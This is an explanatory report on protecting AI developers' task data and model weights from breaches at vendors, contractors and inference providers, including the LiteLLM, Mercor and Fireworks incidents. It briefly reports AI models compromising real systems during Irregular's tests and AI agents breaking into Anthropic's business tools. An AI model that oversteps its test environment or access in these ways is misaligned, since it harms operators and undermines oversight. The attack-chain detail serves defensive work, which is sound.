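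Breaches at different vendors aren't independent. Two data vendors that both installed LiteLLM on the morning of 24 March could have been breached on the same day. A supplier can also repeat a mistake across customers. *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more* (Martin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta each had a model compromise real computer systems during tests set up by one firm, Irregular, which blamed "the exact same evaluation-environment issue" for all three incidents. A developer that splits its work between vendors should therefore ask whether they share software or subcontractors.

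Using more vendors also means negotiating more contracts and training more people. Graders at different companies will apply the same criteria a little differently, so someone has to reconcile their scores. A small developer may be able to supervise only two vendors properly.

### Hiding names

Mercor's managers never told Katya whose model the project was for, referring only to "the client". Withholding the name takes almost no effort, and workers who don't know it can't reveal it if they complain about the job online. It can also improve the grading, because people who don't know which model wrote an answer can't favour it because of who made the model.

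Hiding a developer's name from a vendor's workers offers less protection against a thief inside the vendor's systems, where invoices, contracts and managers' messages presumably identify the client. To hide names there too, the developer has to use code names in everything it sends and change them from project to project. The vendor will still know who pays it, and workers may guess who the client is because models' responses have recognizable patterns.

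A code name can't hide the subject of the work, since a folder of questions about tax law shows that somebody is training a model on tax law. The Mythos group also reportedly used fairly ordinary information about how Anthropic does things, so a developer shouldn't rely on outsiders' ignorance of such details to protect access to a model.

Secrecy also has a drawback for workers, who can't decide whether they object to the work if they don't know who it is for or what its purpose is.

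### Keeping the work on the developer's own systems

The most effective way to protect task data from a vendor's breach is to keep the data off the vendor's systems. Contractors log in to a website or remote desktop that the developer runs, where they read the instructions and model answers and enter their grades. The vendor recruits and pays the contractors and knows how many hours they worked, so an intruder in its systems would find the contractors' records but not the tasks.

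At Calder, the fictional developer, cutting retention to 30 days still left 60,000 prompts, answers and grades with its data vendor. If Calder did all the grading on its own site and exported nothing, the vendor would hold none.

The vendor's monitoring software could still capture the prompts and answers that Calder moved to its own site. Data vendors use such software to check that people are working, and lawsuits against Mercor concern screenshots of contractors' computers. If Calder's 300 graders each work 20 hours a week and the software takes a screenshot every ten minutes, the vendor collects 36,000 screenshots a week, or about 154,000 in 30 days. Many would show the prompts and answers. Calder would have to forbid screenshots during its sessions and check the work another way, such as by recording when each grader opens and finishes a task.

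Instructions leak through chat in the same way. Graders need somewhere to ask what an instruction means, and if they ask in the vendor's Slack, the instructions will end up there piece by piece. The developer therefore has to provide the chat channel as well.

A remote desktop can block copying and downloading, which makes it slow to take thousands of records. But a worker can still photograph the screen with a phone, and a rival may want only a few pages of grading rules.

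The main drawbacks are expense and delay. A remote desktop is slower to work on than a local program. Katya first heard of Mercor through an advertisement for copywriting work starting at $45 an hour. At that rate, slowing Calder's 300 graders by 5% would waste 300 hours and $13,500 a week, before the cost of running the system. That expense seems reasonable for work on an unreleased model but excessive for grading answers anybody could get from a public chatbot.

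When a developer brings contractors onto its own systems, the vendor holds less of the developer's material, but the vendor's staff can now log in to those systems, which exposes the developer in a new way. The Mythos group got in through an environment connected with a vendor, and The Next Web attributes the breach to a gap between Anthropic's controls on its own systems and the vendor's. A developer gains little from building a special environment for contractors if it then monitors that environment less closely than its main systems.

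### One person, one device

Every contractor should have an account in their own name. A shared login causes the same problems as a key that several vendors share.

The developer can also tie each account to a device, so that logging in requires a secret key stored on a particular computer or a small physical token. A stolen password then doesn't work without that device. If the intruder at Mercor used a stolen Tailscale credential from another machine, this requirement might have stopped the intrusion.

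Such a rule failed at LiteLLM in October 2026, when attackers published a malicious version of the library for the second time that year. Jensen and Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, explain that an engineer normally starts a release and a special account, locked to a physical device in the office, approves it. The company had relaxed the rule that week to issue fixes faster, letting any engineer approve a release that another had started. The attackers had stolen two engineers' tokens, and used one to start the release and the other to approve it.

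The device rule might not have protected LiteLLM, because the intruder also had a token belonging to the owner of the company's code repositories and could have switched the rule off. Jensen and Wang think the intruder used the engineers' tokens to avoid leaving conspicuous log entries. Even so, with the rule in force, the intruder would have had to either be noticed or give up. The company had suspended the rule the week of the intrusion, for a reason most engineering managers would have accepted.

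The main drawback of device rules for contractors is slower hiring. Mercor once asked a contractor, Katya, to sign a contract and join an introductory call 45 minutes later, on a Sunday evening. A developer that mails each worker a security key can't hire that fast, but using the chip already in the worker's computer takes only minutes. If a new project can wait a few days, a mailed key has the advantage that it also works on a replacement laptop.

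A device key shows that someone is using a known computer but reveals nothing about what else is on it. Software that manages the whole computer can reveal much more, which can be intrusive for the many contractors who work on their own machines. A developer that needs that much control should lend them a laptop.

Device rules have no effect on a contractor who misuses their own account. Whether they would have hindered the Mythos group depends on who logged in and from where, which is unclear from the press reports.

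### One model at a time

If a contractor's account can open only the models they are working on, they can't use another model even if they know where to find it. Mythos seems the clearest case for this rule. Checking each account's permission for each model would probably have kept the whole group out if the contractor's job didn't involve Mythos. If it did, the check would have let the contractor in, and only the device rule or monitoring could have stopped the others.

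Suppose Calder has 12 models in testing and 300 contractors, each of whom needs two. If every contractor's account opens all 12, there are 3,600 combinations of contractor and model. Granting access to each model separately reduces that to 600, a fall of 83%. New models should be closed to everyone by default, because a model is most secret in the days before its announcement, when staff are busiest and most likely to leave a setting unchanged.

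Somebody has to approve those 600 permissions and remove them when projects end. Katya's first project stopped after two days, and her next was unrelated. At that pace, permissions that an administrator has to remove by hand will pile up, so they should expire automatically after a week or two. Some graders will then lose access they still need.

Permissions also give less protection as the number of legitimate users grows. David Lindner, a security chief interviewed by Quiroz-Gutierrez, thought that thousands of people probably had access to Mythos across the companies Anthropic had approved, and that a leak was nearly inevitable. A developer can ask each partner for a list of named users, but large companies may resist, and the developer has little way to check that only those people have access.

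### Workers' passports and screenshots

The lawsuits over the Mercor breach concern workers' data. The first, filed on 1 April, alleges that the breach exposed more than 40,000 people to identity theft. The OECD's *Mercor Faces Lawsuits After AI Training Data Breach Exposes Sensitive Worker Information*, an AI-generated summary of press coverage, reports at least seven class actions over exposed data, including biometrics and computer screenshots. The plaintiffs also object to Mercor collecting some of this data in the first place.

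If Lapsus$'s figures are right, video interviews and identity documents made up nearly three-quarters of what it took. The vendor needs much of this material only briefly. After checking a passport against a person's face, it could record the result and delete the scan. It could also delete an interview soon after deciding whether to hire the person. It has to keep tax and payment details for longer.

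Developers bear some responsibility for what thieves can steal, because they want to verify the identity of the people handling their secrets, and each extra check creates another record. Background checks and video interviews may catch impostors, but they wouldn't stop a contractor with a genuine identity from sharing access. Limiting what an account can open works equally well whether or not the contractor is honest, and it requires collecting almost no information about them.

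### Waiting a few days before updating

Mercor could almost certainly have avoided the LiteLLM malware by waiting three days before installing updates. The malicious versions were on PyPI for a few hours on 24 March, and the intruder was in Mercor's systems from that date.

Pinning a package means recording its exact version and installing only that one, so new code doesn't arrive until somebody accepts it. A lock file also stores a checksum, a number computed from the package's contents, and the installer rejects a file that doesn't match. PyPI worked out from the rate of downloads during the attack that 40% to 50% of LiteLLM installations had no pinned version and took the latest. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made copy of the program with its components pinned, was unaffected in March.

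Pinning doesn't protect a team that updates to a malicious release before it is removed, but waiting to install new releases does. PyPI suggests setting the installer to ignore releases less than three days old, which gives researchers time to find malware and the registry time to remove it. The registry took 3 hours 42 minutes to remove telnyx, another package altered in the same campaign. In October it froze the second malicious LiteLLM release after 1 hour 43 minutes. Waiting one day would have been enough in all three cases.

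The October attack is the better argument for waiting, because other precautions had failed by then. After March, LiteLLM pinned many of its build components, separated the steps of its build system and changed the company that certified its compliance. But in May it accidentally published a master key, and it removed the file without cancelling the key. An intruder used that key in October to have LiteLLM's own system build and sign a malicious version, so customers who checked the signature would have found it valid. This time the Docker images were malicious too. According to Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, people downloaded the package about 49,000 times, and within about four and a half hours of the upload the attacker was trying stolen Amazon cloud credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

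Waiting to install updates also delays urgent security fixes. Cl0p stole files within hours, and a company that waits three days to fix a vulnerability attackers already know about increases its risk. According to PyPI, two common update tools, Dependabot and Renovate, skip the delay for security fixes by default, which avoids most of this problem. Engineers who need a new feature immediately can override the delay for one package.

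The delay also relies on somebody else finding the malware first. In March, PyPI got 13 reports from users. If everyone waited three days, fewer users would send such reports, though researchers who scan new packages would still be looking. A patient attacker can also write malware that does nothing for a week. Customers ran a malicious update from SolarWinds for months before anyone noticed, so a three-day delay would not have helped them.

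A developer can set the delay on its own machines in an afternoon, but it can't set it on a vendor's machines, and in March the delay was needed on Mercor's. The developer can ask a vendor to adopt the same rule, but it will have trouble checking that the vendor follows it when busy. Even LiteLLM relaxed its own release rule in a busy week. If task data stays on the developer's own systems, its security doesn't depend on whether the vendor follows the rule.

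## Using cloud and inference providers without exposing model weights

An AI developer can keep its grading tasks on its own systems, but many developers don't own enough specialised chips to run their models. They rent machines from a cloud provider or pay an inference provider to run the models, which puts the weights in someone else's data centre. In October 2026, attackers got into one inference provider, Fireworks AI, twice.

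### The breaches of 6 and 24 October

Fireworks runs openly available AI models for more than 10,000 customers and helps them train their own versions. On 6 October it found someone misusing its internal credentials. *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026) explains that the intruder had reached the settings of jobs that customers run to evaluate models. Those settings included API keys and tokens that customers had stored as secrets. Fireworks said at first that it had no evidence of access to customers' models, datasets or training data.

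A month later, Fireworks had to correct this. It had hired Unit 42, the investigations team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, which found that the intruder had also reached account and billing information, according to Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. For a limited set of accounts, the intruder had also reached secrets, datasets and incomplete models. Fireworks has not explained how the intruder got the company's internal credentials.

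The 24 October breach began a day earlier, when attackers broke into a cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research and development machines. The next day they used the provider to reach the development machines and run a program of their own, which exposed more customer data. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) reports that a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg the breach included tens of thousands of files. The cloud provider was a fourth party to Fireworks' customers, who had no say in choosing it.

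Fireworks' November update covers both breaches. 杨 (2026), in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报*, gives the most detailed list of the data involved.

| Data | What Fireworks reported |
|---|---|
| Names, descriptions and creation dates of customers' resources | Exposed |
| Addresses, invoices, balances and usage records | Exposed |
| Secrets, parts of datasets, incomplete model weights | Exposed for a limited set of accounts |
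| Payment card numbers | Never stored |
| Requests to models and the models' answers | No evidence of exposure |

The seriousness of the theft depends heavily on what "incomplete" means. If the thieves copied half of a model's file, they probably can't run it, but a model that Fireworks had saved partway through training will run and may be nearly as good as the finished version. Press reports describe the weights as unfinished, which suggests the worse case, though Fireworks' phrase fits either.

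### The market for stolen model access

Fireworks blames a criminal group that sells stolen access to AI models, a business known as LLMjacking. Bot Mutiny's *Fireworks AI Breach Exposed Uber Driver Licenses* (2026) notes that this is Fireworks' own claim. The claim may apply only to the 6 October breach, since Bloomberg reported that Fireworks gave no information about who was behind the later one.

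An LLMjacker steals a company's API key for an AI model and sells others access to the model at the company's expense. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes an underground market for such keys. Greig quotes figures of more than $100,000 in fraudulent charges in a single day, and as much as $1 million at some organizations before they cut the thieves off.

In *“Black October” for AI Developer Platforms*, Read and McCarthy (2026), of the security company Wiz, trace two stolen keys to a breach at an AI platform they don't name. They report that the thieves tested both keys within 30 minutes of the theft, then sent between 14 and 120 requests a day, apparently to check that the keys still worked. After four days, the thieves used one of the keys to make about 800,000 requests in 30 hours. The owner could have avoided nearly all of the charges by replacing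 that key during the first four days. A hard limit on daily spending would also have helped, though it might shut down a product on a busy day.

At least nine AI platforms disclosed breaches in October, and reports of three more had appeared by 3 November. In all the public reports, the attackers were searching for stored environment variables, especially keys that gave access to AI models. Other companies also hold such keys. After its own breach, Braintrust, which helps companies test AI applications, told customers to replace the keys they had stored with it, according to SecurityWeek.

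Fireworks has reported no theft of complete models, but this is poor evidence that its storage kept them safe, because the attackers apparently wanted keys. A thief with a key to a top model can sell access almost at once, but needs expensive machines to run stolen weights. An intelligence service that wanted weights would have looked for different files and might have stayed longer.

Attackers with stolen access can also obtain some of what makes a model valuable without copying its weights. OpenCode and CommandCode, two of the platforms breached in October, said their attackers were attempting distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers.

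### How the thieves reached data from Uber, Cursor and Notion

Three Fireworks customers have described what they lost: Uber, the ride-hailing company; Cursor, the maker of an AI coding tool; and Notion, the maker of software for documents and notes.

| Customer | How the attackers got in | What they reached |
|---|---|---|
| Uber | Fireworks' valid credentials for a cloud environment that Uber had built | Driver's licence data of more than 149,000 people |
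| Cursor | An access key that Cursor had issued to Fireworks | Records of coding sessions, then credentials inside them, then internal tools |
| Notion | Data that Fireworks had retained | AI chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of workspaces |

Each company traces its loss to Fireworks, but David notes that no public statement confirms that a single intrusion caused all three losses. The attackers read Uber's data on 7 October, so they can't have used the route that opened on 24 October. Notion's timeline starts with a warning from Fireworks on 2 November and doesn't date the theft.

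In *Uber drivers' licence data stolen in Fireworks AI hack*, Stan (2026) found it unclear why an AI inference provider had driver's licence data. According to David, the data was in a cloud environment that Uber had set up for Fireworks, so it may never have been on Fireworks' own servers. In that case, Fireworks' access to that environment exposed the drivers' data, which would not have appeared on a list of the data Fireworks itself stored.

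Uber's alerts never fired, probably because the credentials were genuine. The credentials still worked a day after Fireworks had discovered the misuse and begun to contain it. Stan's total from early state filings was 7,870 people in three states. *Hackers Take Uber Data For A Ride, Stealing Nearly 150,000 Driver Licenses* (Lilly, 2026) gives the later figure of more than 149,000.

Cursor's key opened a storage area containing coding-agent traces, which record what a user asked an AI to do and what it did. Most were from 2025, and the users' settings had allowed Cursor to train models on them. Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* explains how the attacker got from there to Cursor's own tools:

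1. The attacker copied the traces. A few contained credentials that nobody had removed.
2. Those credentials opened several outside tools that Cursor used. The attacker found old source code there, along with customer-support data and more credentials.
3. On 29 October the attacker used a stolen credential to put a malicious copy of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, in the store where Cursor users download extensions.

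The malicious copy was available for about 11 hours, and up to 5,000 users may have received it. Cursor had made the storage area read-only, which kept the attacker from altering the traces, but the damage came from reading them. Fewer than 0.01% of Cursor's customers had API credentials in the traces, but those credentials were enough to start the attack chain.

Cursor could have stopped the attack at its first step by searching the traces for credentials before sharing them, much as Okta's customers could have cleaned their browser recordings. Cursor now scans its code repositories and some other internal data for secrets. It has also limited which networks its vendors' credentials can be used from, where the services allow this.

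Notion lost chats that it had sent to Fireworks for Insights, a feature that tells customers how they use AI. Notion's *Fireworks AI incident* (2026) says that, for the vast majority of affected workspaces, nothing attached to the chats identified the writer or the workspace. This limits the harm, unless people typed their own names or passwords into a chat.

Fireworks had promised Notion in a contract that it would keep no data. KIberblick's *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (2026) quotes Notion as saying it learned during its investigation that "data was retained from the Fireworks endpoints that we used".

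Fireworks, however, says that its inference service keeps nothing by default and that it has no evidence of requests leaking. Both accounts could be true if the no-retention promise covered only live requests and Notion's chats went through batch jobs, in which the customer uploads a file of inputs for the provider to process. Neither company has confirmed this, but Notion did use Fireworks for classification jobs, and after the breaches Fireworks turned off self-service dataset uploads and downloads for batch jobs. A developer that buys a no-retention service should check which of the provider's products the promise covers.

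### Why the provider can usually read the weights

Encrypting stored weights is worthwhile, but a provider that runs a model normally has to decrypt them:

1. The provider stores the weights on disk as an encrypted file.
2. When a server starts, its software obtains the key and decrypts the file.
3. The software loads the numbers into the memory of the chips that will run the model.
4. For each piece of an answer, the chips multiply those numbers by others that they have calculated from the user's text.

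A server with ordinary chips has to decrypt a model's weights to run it, because methods for calculating with encrypted numbers are far too slow for a large model. Anyone who fully controls the server can therefore copy the weights from its memory, or request the key as the server does. Cl0p defeated MOVEit's encryption in the same way.

The developer first decides whether the provider needs the weights. Many customers of the inference provider Fireworks run open models that anyone can download, so their only secret weights are the changes they made in training. A company with a valuable model of its own can rent machines from a large cloud company and run the model itself. The cloud company still controls the hardware and underlying software, but its staff don't operate the model or need a copy of the weights.

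Calder, the fictional AI developer, might let an inference provider run a small, older model whose theft it could tolerate, and keep its best model in its own cloud account. It would then have to pay for idle chips when demand is low and employ engineers to fix the servers at night. Those costs seem reasonable for protecting its main asset, but a company with five engineers may not be able to manage it.

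### Keeping the decryption key

The large cloud companies let customers control their own encryption keys and, in some cases, keep them on machines outside the cloud. Each server then has to get the key from the customer before it can load the weights.

This gives the developer a record of every copy that starts. If Calder's provider says it started 20 servers last week and Calder's log shows 21 requests for the key, the extra request needs an explanation. The developer can also refuse further requests after a breach, but that doesn't affect servers that have already loaded the model or recover a readable copy that a thief has taken.

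It is unclear whether customer-held keys would have protected the models at Fireworks. The keys would have helped if the thieves had copied encrypted files straight from storage, but the thieves would have received readable files if their credentials or their program on the development machines could also request keys.

The developer takes on a new risk of outages, because servers can't restart while its key service is down. If it loses the key, it can't decrypt the stored weights, so it needs a backup of the key, which thieves can also target.

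### Approving access by the provider's staff

Microsoft's Customer Lockbox and Google Cloud's Access Approval let customers decide whether the provider's support staff may access their data. An engineer at the provider requests access and gives a reason, someone at the customer approves the request, and the permission expires after a set time.

These products help against a curious or dishonest employee. They may not stop an intruder who steals an automated service's credential, because programs that maintain storage or move files often have standing permission and don't need to request access. Fireworks hasn't said what kind of internal credential its intruder used. A developer should therefore ask the provider which of its staff and programs can open customer data without approval, including in emergencies.

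Requiring the developer's approval also slows repairs. If a model fails at 3 a.m. and nobody at the developer answers, the provider's engineer has to wait. The developer can avoid this delay by telling its night staff to approve every request, but that removes most of the protection.

Amazon says it designed its main cloud servers with no way for its own staff to log in or read a customer's data in memory, so there should be no staff access to approve. If this works as described, an attacker with a stolen staff credential can't read that data either. Customers can't inspect the servers, so they have to rely on Amazon and its outside reviewers to confirm this.

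### Confidential computing

Confidential computing protects a program's memory from the company that owns the machine. The processor encrypts the memory with a key that stays inside the chip, so the owner sees only scrambled data if it reads the memory from outside. Nvidia has offered this on its data-centre AI chips since the H100, and Microsoft and Google rent out machines that use it.

The developer needs some proof that the machine really is in this mode before sending it the weights. The chip supplies that proof through attestation:

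1. As the protected software starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of it.
2. The chip signs a report containing the fingerprint, using a key that traces back to the chip's maker.
3. The developer's key service checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the software it has approved.
4. If both are right, the key service sends the decryption key in a form that only this protected software can read.

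A valid report shows that a genuine chip started a particular version of the software in protected mode. A server with altered software would produce a different fingerprint and not get the key. This is much safer than trusting the provider's word, because an intruder with the provider's administrator credentials still can't read the weights from outside the protected software.

The report doesn't show that the software is safe. If the approved program has a flaw that lets a user read its memory, the chip's protections won't prevent the leak. An attacker could also get into the developer's build system and plant code there before anyone takes the fingerprint. In October 2026, an intruder used LiteLLM's own system to build and sign a malicious release. A fingerprint check would presumably have passed a similar release from an AI developer.

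Chips also have flaws that let attackers infer protected data from timing or power use. Researchers have repeatedly found such flaws, and chip makers have had to issue fixes. Attacks by someone with physical access to the server are harder to prevent. In 2025 university researchers attached cheap equipment to a server's memory and recovered a key that an Intel chip used to sign attestation reports. An attacker with such a key can make an unprotected machine appear protected. Chip makers generally don't promise to prevent such physical attacks, so the developer still depends on the locks and guards at the provider's data centre.

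The attackers in the 24 October breach reached Fireworks' machines through the company that hosted them, but Fireworks hasn't explained whether they tried to read the machines' memory from outside or found a working login. Confidential computing would have blocked attempts to read the memory from outside, but not attackers with a working login, because they would have been inside the protected area. The technology is also awkward to use on development machines, where engineers change the software many times a day and need to look inside it when it fails.

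Confidential computing also slows large models, because they have to run across many chips and encrypting the traffic between chips takes time. Some loss of speed is probably acceptable for a frontier model, since the developer can't undo its theft. The case for confidential computing still rests more on its design than on real attacks it has stopped.

### Separating the weights from everything else

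A developer can keep its weights in a cloud account that contains nothing else. Each account has its own permissions, so a credential from the sales department's account doesn't open the weights account unless somebody has connected the two.

Cursor's experience is the best evidence from a real attack. Cursor publishes its app from a code-hosting system separate from the one the intruder read, and it says the intruder never accessed that system or the keys that sign its releases. The intruder was still trying on 1 November, three days after planting the malicious extension. The extension store was less well separated, and the intruder used it to reach Cursor's users.

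A test of Anthropic in the same month suggests the same thing. Cathedral, a security start-up, set AI agents to look for ways into Anthropic's systems under a programme that lets outsiders search for and report flaws. According to *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026), the agents got in through third-party software for sales, human resources and IT, and reached salary details, job offers, meeting transcripts and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models.

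Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had accessed a limited set of these systems, but said that Cathedral had not reached customer conversations, source code or model weights. The two companies disagree about how serious the findings were, and Anthropic says that Cathedral didn't disclose all of its testing. Nobody has named the vendors whose software was at fault.

*Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Cathedral spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software before turning to its business tools. Both this claim and Cathedral's figure of 12 hours can be true if Cathedral counted only the successful route. Anthropic's claim would also mean that the outside software was easier to break into than Anthropic's own.

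The test is weaker evidence for separation than it looks. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, so it may not have tried to reach the weights. Anthropic says it noticed some of the activity and shut it off the same day. A hostile intruder could have used the IT systems to look for passwords or a way into an engineer's laptop, and no public information shows whether that would have worked.

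Developers also have secrets other than their weights. Messages and transcripts about unreleased models can reveal research plans, and Anthropic's separation of the weights didn't protect them. Calder's decision to stop sending research meetings to its transcription vendor would help protect this information.

A separate account for weights needs its own administrators and login rules. If one Okta administrator controls who can enter every account, an attacker who steals that administrator's session can enter the weights account too. Separation also slows work. Researchers use weights daily and will want to copy them somewhere more convenient, and one forgotten copy on a development machine can expose the weights despite the separate account. At Fireworks, attackers who entered through development machines reached customer data, so the data was either on those machines or accessible from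 them.

### Capping outgoing data

Model weights are much larger than the questions and answers that pass between users and a model. A developer can therefore slow the theft of weights without blocking normal use by limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold them.

Calder's best model has a trillion weights of one byte each, so it takes up one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A thief needs about 2.2 hours to copy it at 1 gigabit per second, or 9.3 days at 10 megabits per second.

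| Limit on outgoing data | Full model, 1 terabyte | Compressed model, 500 gigabytes | Customised part only, 200 megabytes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 1.1 hours | 1.6 seconds |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 11 hours | 16 seconds |
| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 4.6 days | 2.7 minutes |

The middle column applies if the thief first compresses each weight to half its size, which usually makes a model only a little worse. The last column applies to companies that have customised an open model, many of which train a small add-on file and leave the original weights unchanged. A thief can download the original from the internet and needs to steal only the add-on, so a cap gives these companies almost no protection.

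A cap slows the theft, but the developer still has to notice it before the copy is complete. Read and McCarthy list a breach at Brev, an Nvidia service, that ran from 4 to 20 October. In 16 days, a thief could copy Calder's full model at 10 megabits per second and have almost a week left. The developer therefore also needs an alarm that goes off when outgoing traffic stays near the cap, and someone who will act on it.

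The limit also has to apply to all the machines together. If ten servers can each send 10 megabits per second, a thief who uses all ten can copy the weights in 22 hours. The equipment that enforces the limit should be outside those servers, or an intruder who controls them can remove the limit. Network limits don't prevent someone from physically stealing a disk that holds the weights.

Legitimate traffic also has to fit under the cap. A token, the unit of text that a model produces, averages about four bytes in English. At ten megabits per second, a connection carries 1.25 million bytes a second, or 312,500 tokens, which is enough for 6,250 users who each receive 50 tokens a second. But services often wrap each token in formatting, and at 100 bytes per token the same connection would serve only 250 users. Calder could add the formatting on a machine past the capped connection, which takes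 some engineering but recovers most of the capacity. A model that produces video would need a much higher cap.

Sometimes Calder will need to move the weights itself, for example to a new data centre. It will then have to lift the cap, and it should require two people to approve each exception and set an end time.

Calder can set the cap on outgoing traffic for machines in its own cloud account, but only the provider can set it at an inference provider. Calder would share the provider's outgoing connection with thousands of other customers, so the theft of one model could easily go unnoticed in that traffic unless the provider set a limit for each model.

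### What developers have committed to

In May 2025, Anthropic announced stricter security for its most capable models. The changes included some of these controls, such as limits on data leaving the systems that hold the weights and a requirement that two people approve access to the weights. Anthropic aimed these controls mainly at criminals and other non-state attackers, and did not promise to stop a state that specifically targeted the company.

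The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy in force at the time required the company to document how its models would meet the same standard when they ran in a partner's environment with different safeguards. This matters because Anthropic sells access to Claude through other companies' clouds. But outsiders can't tell from this requirement whether a particular partner has a cap, or how low it is.

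OpenAI argued in May 2024 for AI chips that could attest to their identity, so that weights would stay encrypted until they reached an authorized chip. It presented this as something the industry needed to develop, so the proposal is not evidence of what OpenAI uses.

The European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI is broader. Its signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. It calls for them to keep a register of every place where they store unreleased weights, which should include vendors' machines, and to use confidential computing "where appropriate". Each company decides what is appropriate, so it could comply without using confidential computing on the servers that run its models for the public, where the loss of speed would be most expensive.

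## Judging a vendor's security before and during the contract

A cap on outgoing data protects a model hosted by an inference provider only if the provider sets the cap, and the developer usually can't log in to check. Customers have the same problem with most vendors, so they have to use answers, reports and tests to judge security they can't see. The vendor writes or pays for many of these.

| Instrument | Who produces it | What it examines | Period covered |
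|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | The vendor's staff | The vendor's description of its own practices | The day they answer |
| SOC 2 report | An accounting firm that the vendor pays | Whether the vendor's stated controls exist and work | One date (Type 1) or several past months (Type 2) |
| ISO 27001 certificate | A certification body that the vendor pays | How the vendor manages security risks | Three years, with yearly checks |
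| Outside rating | A rating company | What anyone can see from the internet | Continuous |
| Penetration test | Hired specialists | Whether they can break into agreed systems | Days or weeks |
| Contract clause | Both sides' lawyers | Nothing, but it creates duties | The length of the contract |

### What the instruments can and can't see

For *Trust, Because You Can't Verify*, Kelso, Soneji and colleagues (2024) interviewed 13 technology leaders at seven American universities. The universities often start a vendor review with a standard questionnaire of about 300 questions. One interviewee said a vendor could lie and the university would have no way to tell. Another treated two-word answers as a warning sign. Questionnaires don't help with software that never reaches the reviewers, such as the $40-a-month applications that departments buy for themselves.

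For a SOC 2 report, an outside accountant checks a sample of cases to test whether the vendor follows the controls it describes, such as closing a former employee's accounts within a day. Corporate Compliance Insights describes how buyers tend to relax and move on once they have the report. They would learn more by reading it, because it lists the products it covers, the tests that failed and the precautions left to customers. A report on a vendor's main product may leave out its support system, the kind of system where an intruder at Okta found session tokens.

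An ISO 27001 certificate shows that the vendor has a process for finding and handling risks. It doesn't limit how long the vendor keeps data. The vendor chooses which offices and products the certificate covers, so a customer should ask for the scope statement.

Rating companies such as Bitsight and SecurityScorecard look for outward signs of neglect, including outdated software and infected machines. They don't need the vendor's permission, but they can't see how many employees are allowed to open customers' files. They also have little to scan at small companies that run everything on a large cloud provider's machines.

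A penetration tester can find flaws that an auditor would not look for. But the vendor normally decides which systems the tester may attack, and may show customers only a summary of the results.

### Whether ratings predict incidents

The best evidence on security ratings comes from insurance data. Marsh McLennan's *Quantifying relationships between cybersecurity performance and likelihood of cybersecurity incidents* matched Bitsight's ratings of 12,000 insured companies with the incidents they reported from 2018 to 2021. About 2.35% had an incident in a given year. Companies rated from 300 to 500 were 4.8 times as likely to have one as companies rated 750 or more. Companies rated between 700 and 750 had almost the same likelihood as those rated 750 or more.

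Marsh McLennan's study is more credible than the raters' own figures because Bitsight did not see the claims data. *Reliable Remediation Impact Prediction for Black-Box Security Ratings* (2026) quotes two of the raters' figures, a fivefold difference for Bitsight and a 13.8-fold difference for SecurityScorecard. However, Marsh McLennan's study covered only companies that had bought insurance, and it describes no adjustment for their size or industry. The overall rating was only the fifth-best predictor. The best was how quickly a company patched its software, so a customer might do better to ask for that grade.

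A vendor with a poor rating will still probably get through the year without reporting an incident. The safest group's incident rate must have been below the 2.35% average, so the lowest-rated group's was below about 11% in a typical year.

Sarabi, Karir and Liu (2025), in *Scoring the Unscorables*, tried to identify victims from the software visible on their websites. They compared victims on two lists of known attacks with 3,971 other organizations. When their model wrongly flagged 10% of the others, it caught between 60.5% and 78% of the victims, depending on the list.

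Suppose Calder, the fictional AI developer, screens 200 vendors this way, and five of them will have an incident this year. At the higher detection rate, the model flags four of those five, along with about 20 vendors that won't have one. Calder could examine the 24 flagged vendors more closely, though it can't drop them all to avoid four incidents.

The real results would probably be worse. The model performed worse when the researchers trained it on one list and tested it on the other. It also treated Siteimprove, a tool that checks websites for accessibility problems, as a sign of risk. That tool is popular with universities and public bodies, which often have to disclose breaches, so the model may partly have learned which organizations report attacks.

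Edwards (2019), in *Risky Business*, found that visible misconfigurations were correlated with malware infections in Bitsight data on nearly 37,000 organizations. An infected office computer is much less serious than a stolen customer database, so this is weaker evidence about breaches.

### Whether questionnaires and certificates predict incidents

Insurance data also suggest that honest answers to questionnaires are informative. Marsh McLennan's *Using data to prioritize cybersecurity investments* paired clients' answers to hundreds of questions with their claims. TechIntelPro's *Marsh McLennan* (2025) reports from a later edition that companies with robust incident response plans were 13% less likely to have a serious incident. The effect is modest and may not carry over to vendors, because a vendor may win a contract by exaggerating on a sales questionnaire, whereas a company that misleads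 its insurer risks losing its cover.

In *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) drew on 19 interviews and 39 forms that vendors had completed about AI products for American local governments. They found that the governments wanted to assess risk, while vendors often treated the forms as marketing. The forms covered how the AI systems worked rather than security, but vendors have much the same incentive when they answer security questions.

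The strongest claims for certification concern Cyber Essentials, a British government scheme that covers five basic technical controls. The NCSC, Britain's cybersecurity agency, reports that certified organizations are 92% less likely to make a claim on cyber insurance. The figure comes from the provider of the free insurance included with the certificate. Organizations that seek a certificate may also have been more careful already, so certification probably explains only part of the difference.

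In a case closer to vendor risk, a large British wealth manager asked more than 2,800 partner firms to get the scheme's stricter certificate. The NCSC reports about 80% fewer security incidents. There was no comparison group, so it is hard to tell how much of the fall came from the certificates, but a drop that large is encouraging. The partners were independent businesses, and many may have lacked the simple controls that the certificate requires.

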